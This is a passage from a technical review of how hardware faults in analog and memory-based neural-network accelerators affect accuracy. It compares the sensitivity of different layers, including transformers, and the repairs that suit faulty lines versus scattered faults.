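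The table gives their results with half a tile flipped. The second and third columns are calculated from the layer and tile sizes.

| Layer | Most weights flipped | Share of the layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (48,000 weights) | 512 | 1.1% | about 61% |
| Second (10,080 weights) | 320 | 3.2% | 61% |
| Last (840 weights) | 160 | 19% | 30% |

Faults in the last layer reduced accuracy the most, although that layer had the fewest wrong weights. A single tile can hold 38% of the last layer but only 2% of the first. When 90% of the cells in a last-layer tile flipped, accuracy fell to 17%. Flipping half of a tile's weights turns its contribution to each sum into noise, while flipping 90% reverses most of that contribution.

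The experiment can't separate the effect of the tile's large share from the special role of the last layer, where each sum is the score of one digit.

### Pixels at one end, class scores at the other

In a fully connected first layer, each row carries one pixel. A dead row in the network above removes one of 400 pixels, and the neighbouring pixels usually contain much the same information. If the row's driver is stuck at full voltage, every picture appears to have a dot of ink in the same place, and changing the threshold can cancel its effect.

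A convolutional first layer with 3×3 filters for colour images has only 27 rows, so a dead row removes one of the 27 weights from every filter.

In the output layer, each column or column pair produces the score for one class. If a score is dead, the network misclassifies the pictures of that class, as in Sawal and Wong's last array. If the score for 7 is stuck high instead, the network labels every picture a 7 and gets only the actual 7s right. The table assumes a network that recognises 97.8% of digits, with all ten digits equally common.

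| Faulty scores | Accuracy if dead | Accuracy if stuck high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 88.0% | 10% |
| 2 of 10 | 78.2% | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 48.9% | 10% |

Each dead output score lowers accuracy by about ten points, but a single score stuck high lowers it to 10%. If a second score sticks equally high and the network breaks ties at random, it classifies half of the pictures of those two digits correctly, which is still 10% of all pictures.

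In *SpikeFI*, Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024) measured the effects of dead neurons, which never fire, and saturated neurons, which fire without pause, in two spiking networks. One network classifies handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy, and the other recognises 11 hand and arm gestures with 86.4%. The researchers made each neuron in both networks faulty, one at a time. In the output layer of the digit network, a dead neuron lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and a saturated one lowered it to an average of 10%.

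In the gesture network, an output neuron that fires too easily can have the same effect as a saturated one. When Spyrou and colleagues greatly increased the time constant that controls how a neuron adds up its inputs, accuracy fell to 9.09%, equivalent to getting only one of the eleven classes right.

They also damaged every connection between the last hidden layer and the output layer. Only a few connections reduced accuracy when dead or strongly negative, and usually only slightly. Strongly positive connections did more harm because they can make an output neuron fire almost constantly. They did not test connection faults in earlier layers, so their comparison between layers covers only faulty neurons.

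In a crossbar, a score may stick high because an amplifier or converter at the foot of the column fails. A column full of stuck-on cells does not always have this effect. *Fault-Tolerant Character Recognition in Neuromorphic Systems Using RRAM Crossbar Arrays* (Shirinzadeh, Kole and colleagues) simulates a letter recogniser with 784 rows for the pixels and 26 columns, each storing the picture of one letter. Inked pixels put +1 volt on their rows, blank pixels put −1 volt, and the column with the highest current wins. If every cell in a column is stuck on, its current is proportional to the number of inked pixels minus the number of blank ones. That is negative for any letter that covers less than half the picture, so the column hardly ever wins and behaves much like a dead one.

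This crossbar holds a complete one-layer network, so each column produces a class score. Shirinzadeh and colleagues scattered stuck-on, stuck-off and flipped cells in equal proportions and averaged 100 trials. Accuracy stayed almost perfect at fault rates below 20% and was 89.8% at 50%. By calculation, two-thirds of their faulty cells have the wrong value, so a fault rate of 50% makes one cell in three wrong.

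One dead column contains only 3.8% of the cells, but the recogniser would probably lose the corresponding letter, and accuracy would fall to about 96%. A far larger number of scattered faults barely lowers accuracy. But the task is unusually easy, because the test pictures are the same 26 pictures that the crossbar stores.

*FAMCroNA* (Yadav, Thangkhiew and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in a crossbar with 784 rows and one column for each of ten digits. With 1% of cells stuck, accuracy usually changed by about one point, but in some runs it fell by more than five. In those runs, at least 40% of the faults were in the same column.

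One per cent of this crossbar is 78 cells, so about 31 faulty cells (40% of the faults) in a column of 784 were enough to damage the recognition of that digit. If the fault positions were independent, the chance of any column receiving that many would be less than one in a billion. The program therefore probably placed the faults in clusters, although Yadav and colleagues describe the positions as random.

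### Depth and cell resolution

An error in the last layer directly changes the output scores, whereas an error in an early layer first passes through many other layers. In the random networks analysed earlier, the error grows at every layer, but a trained network can also reduce or remove it. For example, a rectifier outputs zero whether its input sum is −2 or −5, and a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each window.

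Yadav and colleagues measured the share of stuck cells that networks of different depths could tolerate. For each network, they injected faults at random positions, retrained it with the stuck cells held fixed, and increased the share of faults until accuracy fell by more than one point. The table gives the largest share that networks for handwritten digits could tolerate. A one-bit cell has two levels of conductance and a five-bit cell has 32.

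| Bits per cell | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Extra layers changed the limit by at most one percentage point, and not always upwards. Cell resolution mattered more. One likely reason is masking, since a stuck one-bit cell often has the right value and a stuck five-bit cell rarely does. The networks with five-bit cells also had more accuracy to lose, since with two hidden layers they started at 92.7%, compared with 82.5% for one-bit cells.

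The ratio of stuck-off to stuck-on cells made little difference, even at 1 to 10 or 10 to 1. Xiong and colleagues, however, found a large gap in a network they did not retrain.

These limits are averages over all layers of a network. Yadav and colleagues report that the last layer was more sensitive than the others, because its errors affect the classification directly, but they give no separate figures for it.

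Depth has a stronger effect when all layers share the same hardware. Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues (2020), in *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, modelled a systolic array, a grid of digital multipliers that processes the layers one after another. One faulty multiplier damages every layer that uses it. The calculated chance of a wrong output rose steadily as the number of layers increased from one to five. In a crossbar chip that gives each layer its own cells, a broken wire damages only one layer. A crossbar chip that reuses the same array for several layers would behave more like the systolic array.

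### Convolution multiplies the effect of a fault

In the SpikeFI experiments, faulty neurons in the first two layers of the digit network did not reduce accuracy, and only 2% of the neurons in the third layer reduced it when faulty. Saturated neurons reduced accuracy in the first convolutional layer of the gesture network and in the fully connected layer before the output in both networks.

These early layers are convolutional, and each fault affected one neuron, which is one position in one feature map. A dead crossbar column removes the whole map, or 784 neurons for a 28 by 28 map, so these results do not show that early columns are safe.

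Each weight also has more influence in a convolutional layer than in a fully connected one. A filter that moves over a 32 by 32 pixel picture uses each weight at up to 1,024 positions, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once per picture. A fully connected layer also usually has many more weights, so the same number of faulty weights does very different amounts of damage in the two layers.

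Both effects matter for the most detailed comparison of layers in binary networks, *Evaluating the Impact of Racetrack Memory Misalignment Faults on BNNs Performance* by Bereholschi, Yayla and colleagues. The paper studies networks whose weights are in racetrack memory, which stores many bits along one magnetic wire. To read a bit, the chip shifts all the bits along the wire until the right one reaches the reading point. If a shift goes one step too far or stops one step short, the chip reads the neighbour of every intended bit.

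A misalignment is thus a kind of line fault, since it affects all the bits on a wire (up to 64), though a weight stays unchanged if its neighbour has the same value. The simulator, NetDrift, can lay out the weights so that a wire holds consecutive weights of the same neuron or weights of many different neurons. Bereholschi and colleagues don't specify which layout they used for the comparison between layers.

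They exposed one layer at a time to faults, kept the others fault-free, and recorded the accuracy after 100 passes, during which the misalignments accumulated. The table gives the loss for VGG7, a network that classifies small colour photographs with 85.82% accuracy, when each shift has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong. The weight counts are calculated from the layer widths.

| Layer | Weights | Loss, 64-bit wires | Loss, 8-bit wires |
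|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolution) | 1,728 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 2 (convolution) | 36,864 | 69.8 | 33.2 |
| 3 (convolution) | 147,456 | 67.4 | 20.8 |
| 4 (convolution) | 589,824 | 75.8 | 43.9 |
| 5 (convolution) | 1,179,648 | 65.2 | 43.6 |
| 6 (convolution) | 2,359,296 | 75.8 | 27.7 |
| 7 (fully connected) | 8,388,608 | 75.8 | 20.7 |
| 8 (fully connected) | 10,240 | 34.7 | 7.6 |

With 64-bit wires, faults in any one of three layers lowered accuracy by 75.8 points to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, so these results don't show which of the three is most sensitive. With 8-bit wires, which need fewer shifts, the fourth and fifth layers were clearly the most sensitive. The last layer was among the least sensitive, unlike in the experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues.

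The difference may come largely from what each study holds equal across layers. In NetDrift, the error rate applies to each shift. If the chip reads every 64-bit wire once per pass, each wire in any layer has an average of about 0.63 misalignments after 100 passes (63 shifts × 100 passes × 1/10,000). The first layer has about 17 misalignments and the seventh about 83,000, but the share of affected wires is the same.

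The first layer's small size therefore does not fully explain its robustness, and Bereholschi and colleagues give no explanation. Perhaps neighbouring weights in a first-layer filter often have the same sign because they multiply neighbouring pixels, so reading a neighbour instead of the correct weight changes little.

In ResNet-18, a deeper network with shortcuts, sensitivity rose and fell from layer to layer. With 64-bit wires and the same error rate, faults in the first layer lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, in the sixth by 57.0 and in the last by 61.4, from an original 77.5%. Faults in the eighteenth lowered it by only 3.2 points, compared with 45.2 and 51.6 for the layers on either side. Counting the small convolutions in its shortcuts, a standard ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, and the eighteenth in the usual order is one of those convolutions. Faults there leave the main path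 intact, which may be why they do so little damage.

### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Each block adds its results to a running sum that passes through the whole stack.

In *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, Lammie (2026) tested GPT-2-small, which has 12 blocks and 49 weight matrices, by converting one matrix at a time to simulated analog crossbars and leaving the others exact. The crossbars had 512 by 512 cells, with noise based on measurements of real memory cells. Lammie measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and averaged it over ten random draws of the noise.

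| Matrix | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention output, first block | 33.1 |
| First feed-forward matrix, second block | 14.0 |
| Second feed-forward matrix, first block | 12.8 |
| First feed-forward matrix, third block | 11.8 |
| Attention output, last block | 7.3 |
| Final matrix, which scores the next word | 6.4 |
| Attention output, third to eleventh blocks | below 0.22 |

The first attention output matrix was at least 150 times as sensitive as those in the middle. Width cannot explain this difference because the matrices are all 768 by 768, so a comparison between blocks holds the rate, the number of cells and the number of lines equal. Lammie attributes the result to the running sum. The first block's attention output adds to it before other blocks have contributed anything that could dilute the noise, and the noise then reaches every later block.

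Other experiments also found early blocks vulnerable. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), a study of transient errors in graphics processors with 5,000 injected faults per model, reports an error rate of nearly 0.3 for the first layer of Llama3.2-3B and much lower, steadier rates for the middle and later layers. In the smaller Llama3.2-1B, no layer's error rate exceeded 0.1. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) found that the layers of language models responded similarly to errors, with the earlier ones somewhat more vulnerable.

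*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports the opposite for computation faults in three language models. Accuracy was stable with faults in early and middle blocks but fell with faults in the last three or four. The differences were small. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model Phi scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in any of the last three. The proposed explanation is that non-linear functions and the running sum bring a corrupted value back towards its normal range, which takes several blocks.

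The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Lammie's noise changed every weight in a matrix, and perplexity reflects even small changes in the model's predictions. The effect of a single wrong value can shrink over later blocks, and a multiple-choice score changes only if the model chooses another answer. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) supports the general point that position matters. When noise of the same strength was added to one layer at a time, the most sensitive layer of a language model was more than ten times as sensitive as the least sensitive.

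Vision transformers also have some unusually sensitive layers. Read and colleagues added device variation to all layers at once and compared each layer's output with the correct one. In the convolutional network ResNet-50, the typical error was about as large as the output, and it varied little over 54 layers. In the vision transformer Swin-T, the average error was similar, but the error varied more than twice as much between layers and was 25% larger in attention layers than in the others. The error in the final layer was more than three times the size of the correct output, though part of it came from earlier layers, which were also noisy.

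None of these experiments tests a transformer with a dead row or column. In GPT-2-small, a dead column in an attention output matrix would remove one block's contribution to one of the 768 numbers in the running sum, but the other blocks would still contribute to that number.

### What each comparison held equal

The studies disagree about which layer is the most vulnerable, but they did not hold the same quantity equal between layers.

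| Study | Fault | Most vulnerable layer | Held equal between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staudigl and colleagues | Scattered bit-flips in a binary network | Convolutional rather than dense layers | Injection rate |
| Sawal and Wong | Dead rows and circles of cell pairs | Last array | Number of damaged pairs |
| Spyrou and colleagues | One dead or saturated neuron | Output layer | Number of neurons |
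| Bereholschi and colleagues | Misaligned wires | Fourth and fifth of eight layers (VGG7, 8-bit wires) | Error rate per shift |
| Yadav and colleagues | Stuck cells, with retraining | Last layer | Share of faulty cells |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Flipped cells in one tile | Last layer | Size of the tile |
| Lammie | Noise in every weight | Attention output of the first block | Relative strength of the noise |
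| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | Computation faults | Last three or four blocks | Size of the block |

Three of the studies that found the last layer most vulnerable applied the same absolute amount of damage (a neuron, a tile or a number of cell pairs) to each layer. The same amount is a larger share of a small layer, so this choice favours that result.

A calculation with the 400-120-84-10 network shows how much the position of the faults can matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing 1% of the weights lowers accuracy by 4 points in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the last, and that the loss grows in proportion to the share of lost weights. The table gives the accuracy loss in points for four ways of placing the faults.

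| Fault in one layer | First layer | Second layer | Last layer | Most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the weights | **4.0** | 2.0 | 1.0 | First |
| 84 weights | 0.7 | 1.7 | **10.0** | Last |
| One row | 1.0 | **1.7** | 1.2 | Second |
| One column | 3.3 | 2.4 | **10.0** | Last |

For example, a faulty row in the second layer contains 84 of its 10,080 weights, or 0.83%, and lowers accuracy by 0.83 × 2 = 1.7 points. The order of the layers is different in each of the four tests, although the network and its sensitivities are the same. By the same calculation as for the row, one full tile of 32 by 32 cells would lower accuracy by 8.5 points in the first layer and 38 in the last. The last layer would therefore appear the most vulnerable in the design of Chowdhury and colleagues even if its weights were only a quarter as sensitive as they are.

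The purpose of the test determines which quantity to hold equal. To find the single line whose failure would do the most harm, an engineer should compare the loss per line. To predict which layer will cause the most trouble in a large batch of chips, the engineer also has to count the lines, because a layer with more lines will have more failures. In the example, one failed row lowers accuracy by 1.0 point in the first layer, which has 400 rows, by 1.7 points in the second, which has 120, and by 1.2 points in the last, which has 84. If every row is equally likely to fail, the expected losses are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, the same as in the test with 1% of the weights.

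A fair comparison of rows, columns and scattered faults across layers would use one trained network without retraining, damage one layer at a time, and remove the same share of weights in each arrangement. The share can't be very small, because a single column is already 10% of the last layer. At about 10%, the test would remove these lines:

| Layer | Dead columns | Dead rows | Scattered dead weights |
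|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 120 | 40 of 400 | 4,800 |
| Second | 8 of 84 | 12 of 120 | 1,008 |
| Last | 1 of 10 | 8 of 84 | 84 |

A comparison between layers would need every fault to have the same electrical effect, such as both cells of a pair carrying no current, since a score stuck high does far more harm than a dead one. Publishing the layers' dimensions with the loss per line would let others convert the results to a different basis. The damage should also be mild enough to keep accuracy well above chance. Otherwise several layers would fall to the same floor, as they did in NetDrift with 64-bit wires.

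## Which repairs work against faulty lines and which against scattered faults

Repairs differ in how much information about the faults they need. Replacing a column with a spare requires only a list of bad columns, while training a network around stuck cells requires each stuck cell's position and fault type. Some methods need no list in advance and detect wrong results as they occur.

### Spare columns

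One spare column can replace a faulty column regardless of how many cells in it are faulty. In a tile of 256 by 256 cells, a single spare is therefore enough to repair 256 faulty cells in one column. If 256 faulty cells are scattered at random, they affect about 162 columns, and replacing all of those columns would take as many spares.

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives a formula for the share of usable tiles. A tile with $M$ column pairs and $r$ spare pairs survives if at most $r$ pairs fail. If each fails independently with probability $p_c$, the share is

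$$Y = \sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{M}{k} p_c^k (1-p_c)^{M-k}$$

When each tile has 256 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, 77% of tiles work without spares, 97% with one spare and 99.8% with two. These figures apply if the spares themselves have no faults.

In the same analysis, a column pair with scattered faults counts as failed if it has lost a single weight. Even on the optimistic assumption that a weight is lost only when both of its cells fail, with 10.8% of cells stuck, 95% of the pairs in a 256-row tile would lose at least one weight, too many for any practical number of spares to replace.

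A network can usually tolerate one lost weight, so requiring every cell to work is too strict. Wang, Park and Lu, in *Device Variation Effects on Neural Network Inference Accuracy*, say that a small share of open cells does no meaningful harm, but that every column with a shorted cell needs a spare. The number of spares needed therefore depends on how common shorts are. In an array with 256-cell columns, 2.5% of columns contain a short if one cell in 10,000 is shorted, and 92% do if one in 100 is.

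A spare column is no help against a dead row, because the row crosses the spare too. That repair needs a spare row.

### Checksum columns

In each row, a checksum column stores the sum of the weights in the other columns, so its output should equal the sum of their outputs. The example below adds a third output to the earlier small layer. It also includes a weighted checksum, which counts column A once, B twice and C three times.

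| Input | A | B | C | Checksum | Weighted checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **4** | **7** | **17** | **35** |

If column B fails, the outputs are 6, 0 and 7. Their sum is 13, which is 4 too low, and their weighted sum is 27, which is 8 too low. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the fault is in the second column, and the chip adds the missing 4 to that column's output.

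This scheme fails when several columns are faulty. If A and C each read 2 too low, the outputs are 4, 4 and 5, and the two sums are again 13 and 27. The chip would wrongly raise B from 4 to 8 and leave A and C uncorrected. Scattered faults cause this problem because they usually affect many columns.

The checksums cannot detect a dead row. If the third row dies, the outputs become 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 5, and the checksum column also gives 5 because it is missing the same row. A dead row has the same effect as an input of zero to that row, and the checksum matches the sum of the outputs for any input.

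Parrini, Soliman and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations*, locate the faulty column with two sets of checksums. One set adds up the columns within each array, and the other adds up the columns in the same position across several arrays that receive the same inputs. The fault lies where the two mismatches cross. The chip can correct several columns in one array, or one column position in several arrays. If several positions in several arrays are faulty, it cannot correct them and repeats the calculation, which helps only if the errors are temporary.

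Simulations of ResNet-20 added random errors to the column outputs, using error models for two memory technologies. With resistive memory, the errors cut accuracy to 64% of its original value, and checksums restored it to 96%. With ferroelectric transistors, accuracy fell to 12% and checksums restored it to 99%. Running three copies of the hardware restored accuracy to 85% with resistive memory and 15% with ferroelectric transistors. Full checksum protection required between 112% and 225% extra cells, compared with 200% for the three copies. The experiments did not include dead rows or columns.

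A test input can reveal a dead row that the checksums miss. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (Khezeli, Zarandi and Cheshmikhani, 2024) describes a chip that applies the maximum voltage to every row before each calculation and compares the four lowest bits of each column's reading with stored values. A dead row would change the reading of most columns. The chip rewrites any column that fails the test, which corrects cells that have drifted but does not repair stuck cells or broken wires.

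More general codes deal with analog outputs that are all slightly wrong even without a fault. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies codes that ignore small errors and locate a limited number of large ones, such as those from stuck or shorted cells. A dead column counts as one large error, however many cells it contains. These codes can miss faults when too many outputs fail together. In one example from the paper, twelve outputs should all be 0, and the code can locate up to five large errors. If seven outputs read 5 and the other five read 3, the decoder treats them all as slightly wrong versions of 4 and reports no fault.

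Some codes do not favour line faults in this way. Roth (2017), in *Fault-Tolerant Dot-Product Engines*, measures errors by total size, so one output that is wrong by 40 counts the same as 40 outputs each wrong by 1.

Another option is to store every layer several times and average the results, which requires no knowledge of the faults. In the *XBTorch* test with 20% of devices stuck, averaging raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%, within 5% of the fault-free result. Averaging suits scattered faults because their errors differ from copy to copy. It also reduces the effect of a line fault. If a column is dead in one of six copies, its averaged output is still five-sixths of the correct value. But repairing a dead column this way takes five extra copies of the layer instead of one spare column.

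### Switching off the worst columns

One repair for a chip without spares is to switch off its worst columns and train the network without them. *Synapse-Neuron-Aware Training Scheme of Defect-Tolerant Neural Networks with Defective Memristor Crossbars* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2022) compares this with training around each faulty cell. The simulated network reads handwritten digits and has 784 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1 and uses a pair of cells, and 10% of the cells are faulty.

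They tested three methods:

- **Switching off.** The 50 columns with the most faults, out of 310, take no part in training or use. Simulations had shown 50 to be the best number.
- **Training around cells.** Training takes account of every stuck cell in a chosen number of columns and ignores the faults in the rest.
- **Both.** The chip switches off the worst columns, trains around the cells in the moderately bad ones, and treats the rest as sound.

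Switching off 50 columns gave better accuracy than training around individual faulty cells when the training covered only a few columns, but worse accuracy when it covered many. Combining the two methods gave better accuracy than either alone over the whole range tested, from 10 to 138 columns. The combined method was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than training around cells at 10 columns, and 3.4 points more accurate than switching off columns at 138.

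The gains were smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With 10 columns trained cell by cell, the combined method outperformed the cell-by-cell method by 0.6 points in a ResNet and 0.8 points in VGG16.

Losing a whole column can reduce accuracy less than keeping one full of stuck cells. An and colleagues explain that a badly damaged column may activate its neuron for almost any input, sending a false signal to the next layer. A neuron that is switched off always sends zero, and training can adjust the other neurons to compensate. If a column fails after training, the other neurons have not been adjusted for its loss.

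The result depends on the type of fault. An and colleagues cite measurements in which about 10% of cells were stuck at low resistance and 4% at high resistance. On the 4-megabit test chip described earlier, most stuck cells were at high resistance. Cells stuck at low resistance are the ones that switch neurons on by mistake, so the advantage of switching columns off would probably shrink on a chip like that.

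The benefit of switching off the worst columns may also depend on whether the faults cluster. If the faults were scattered independently, the worst 50 columns would have about 11% of their cells faulty, hardly more than the average of 10%. If the faults clustered along columns, the worst columns would have a higher share of faulty cells, and switching them off should help more.

Switching off neurons is also safe only in a layer that has more than it needs, such as the hidden layer here, and not in the output layer.

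The main advantage of listing columns instead of individual weights is that the list takes much less storage. By calculation, recording the row, column and type of one faulty weight takes about 21 bits, so a list of all 23,820 faulty weights takes about 500,000 bits. A list of 50 columns takes 450 bits.

### Inverting rows and columns

Malhotra and Gupta reduce the damage from stuck cells by turning harmful faults into masked ones. Their method for binary networks, BNN-Flip, needs a map of all stuck cells but no training. Suppose a column should store +1, +1, −1 and +1, and the first three cells are stuck at −1. Two of them are wrong. If the chip stores the opposite values and reverses the sign of the column's output, the result is mathematically the same, but only one stuck cell is wrong. The chip can also invert a row if it reverses the sign of that row's input.

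Before the chip stores the weights, a program decides which lines to invert. It inverts each row in which harmful stuck cells outnumber harmless ones, then does the same for columns and for row-column pairs, and repeats until nothing improves. In a binary ResNet-18 with 5% of cells stuck at random positions, this method recovered 4.07 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 1.84 on CIFAR-10. The method added less than 3% to the energy use of the array and its converters.

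Malhotra and Gupta did not test dead lines, but the effect of inverting rows on a dead column follows from their design. A single cell stores each weight, conducting for +1 and barely conducting for −1, and digital circuits correct the column total afterwards. A dead column therefore behaves like a column of cells stuck at −1. If its weights should be +1, −1 and +1, inverting the first and third rows makes all three required weights −1, which matches the dead cells. The output is then exactly right because the reversed inputs supply the signs of the weights.

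In principle, inverting rows can fully repair one dead column per array, and inverting columns can do the same for one dead row. A second dead column would need a different set of inverted rows, so the method cannot repair it as well. In a 64-row array, about 29 of the second column's 64 weights would remain wrong, compared with 32 if nothing were done.

Inversion cannot repair even one dead line if the chip stores each weight in a pair of cells and the line is dead in both. The weights on that line are then zero, so reversing their sign changes nothing. Inversion also does not help if the converter at the foot of the column has failed, because that leaves no meaningful result to correct.

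In December 2025, Malhotra and Gupta extended the idea to 8-bit weights stored one bit per cell. Their starting point is to store the nearest value that the stuck cells allow. For example, a 7 is 0111 in binary. If the cell for the 4s is stuck at 0, the chip would normally store 0011, or 3, but it can store 1000, or 8, which is wrong by only 1. Two further methods widen the choice:

- **Sign-flip** stores either a column of weights or its negative, whichever fits the stuck cells better.
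- **Bit-flip** inverts any of the eight bit columns separately. The chip recovers the correct result by subtracting the column's output from the sum of the inputs.

Sign-flip and bit-flip both reduced the accuracy lost to scattered faults in tests on three image classifiers, with up to 5% of cells stuck at random positions and results averaged over 50 runs per fault rate. With nearest-value storage alone, the ResNets lost up to about 11 percentage points of accuracy. Sign-flip roughly halved the loss, and bit-flip usually brought accuracy to within one or two points of the fault-free network. A vision transformer on ImageNet lost about 8 points with nearest-value storage, 3 with sign-flip and 1.6 with bit-flip. Sign-flip used at most 0.3% more energy, and bit-flip at most 4.6% more.

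Both methods invert columns but not rows, so they handle dead rows better than dead columns. A dead row puts one faulty cell in each bit column, and bit-flip can mask all of these faults by inverting the columns that need a 1 there. The chip can read a dead bit column only as all 0s or all 1s, so the individual bits are lost. Nearest-value storage still limits the damage. If the top-bit column reads 0, a weight of −3 becomes 0 instead of 125, but a weight of −100 also becomes 0.

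For ternary networks, whose weights are −1, 0 and +1, Malhotra and Gupta propose a different repair called TFix. If a weight should be 0 but one cell of its pair is stuck on, the chip switches the other cell on too, and the two cancel. This recovered 5.11 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 5% of cells stuck. TFix doesn't help on a line where both cells of every pair are dead. The zero weights on that line are already correct, and TFix cannot restore the others. Zeros make up about two-thirds to three-quarters of the weights in their networks.

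### Training on measured defect maps

Most of these tests use invented fault positions, but Borders, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) measured real ones in *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays*. They made 36 chips on one wafer and measured every cell. Each chip had 100 rows and 200 columns of magnetic tunnel junctions, which are memory cells whose resistance depends on the relative direction of two magnetic layers. On the median chip, 99.2% of cells worked. Most of the defective cells were shorted.

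The network had 100 inputs, 90 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and classified handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Borders and colleagues calculated its results from the measured resistances instead of running all the rows at once. A working pair of cells gives a weight of −1, 0 or +1, but a shorted cell acts like a weight of 10 to 80. Networks trained without regard to defects misclassified 4% of digits in software. Their error stayed below 10% on some of the measured chips but was much higher on others.

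Spare columns would not have solved this, because each hidden neuron uses 200 cells. With 0.8% of cells defective, about 72 of the 90 hidden neurons contain at least one bad cell. Training a separate network for each chip, with the defective weights fixed at their measured values, reduced the average error to 5.2%, close to the 4.3% calculated for chips without defects.

The maps show that three of the 36 chips had large defective areas or entire shorted rows, which Borders and colleagues trace to large particles that landed on the wafer. These chips did much worse than the rest even after training on their own maps, and the 5.2% average excludes them. The method's success therefore applies to the chips with scattered defects. Shorted rows are probably harder to train around because the shorts vary from 100 ohms to 1 kilohm. The two cells of a pair then do not cancel, and the row adds a large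 unwanted signal to many neurons at once.

Three chips out of 36 is 8%, but all came from a single laboratory wafer, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate in mass production.

The average also excludes defects in the second layer. Including them caused what Borders and colleagues call a "crippling increase" in error, so they replaced those cells with working ones. They do not settle the cause, but one possible reason is that the hidden neurons limit their output to between −1 and +1, which caps the effect of a short in the first layer, whereas a short in the second layer directly affects a digit's score.

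Training a separate network for each of millions of chips would be impractical, so they also trained one network for all of them. For each batch of pictures, the program drew 100 random defect maps and updated the weights to suit them on average. When the simulated defects counted heavily in training, the error on the real chips came within one or two points of the error in software, but the software error had risen from 4% to about 10%. The program placed each defect independently, so the network never trained on a whole shorted row.

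Khan and colleagues likewise describe their retraining method as a complement to redundant circuits, not a replacement.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

The last repair leaves the array unchanged and adds a small second network, which Sawal and Wong train on the output voltages of their damaged digit circuit. Their 2025 version has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and 330 parameters, about 7% as many as the main circuit. It needs labelled pictures that have passed through the damaged circuit, but no fault map.

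They trained each correction network on one fault shape, using all four sizes and all four arrays, and measured the average gain in accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rows, columns, circles or rings | The same shape | 30 to 40 |
| Circle-complement | The same shape | 15 to 20 |
| Checkerboard | The same shape | 10 to 15 |
| Rows | Columns, or the reverse | 10 to 20 |
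| Rings | Circles, or the reverse | 15 to 25 |
| Checkerboard | Any other shape, or the reverse | less than 5 |

If the column for 7 is dead, a picture of a 7 may leave the other nine scores unusually low, and the second network can learn that pattern. Row faults produce a different pattern, which would explain why about half the gain disappears when the second network is trained on one type of fault and tested on the other.

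A mismatch can also lower accuracy. A network trained on circle-complements reduced it by about 5 points when the last array had a circular fault. A very small correction network, with one hidden neuron and 31 parameters, often gave accuracy 20 to 50 points lower than no correction.

The gains may be smaller on new pictures. Each picture appears four times in the samples, once for each fault size, and Sawal and Wong do not say whether they kept all four in the same set when they split the samples for training and testing. If they split them at random, about 97% of the test pictures also appeared in training with a fault of another size. They did not test randomly scattered faults. The most dispersed shape they tested, a checkerboard, disables half of the array, and the gain on it was small.
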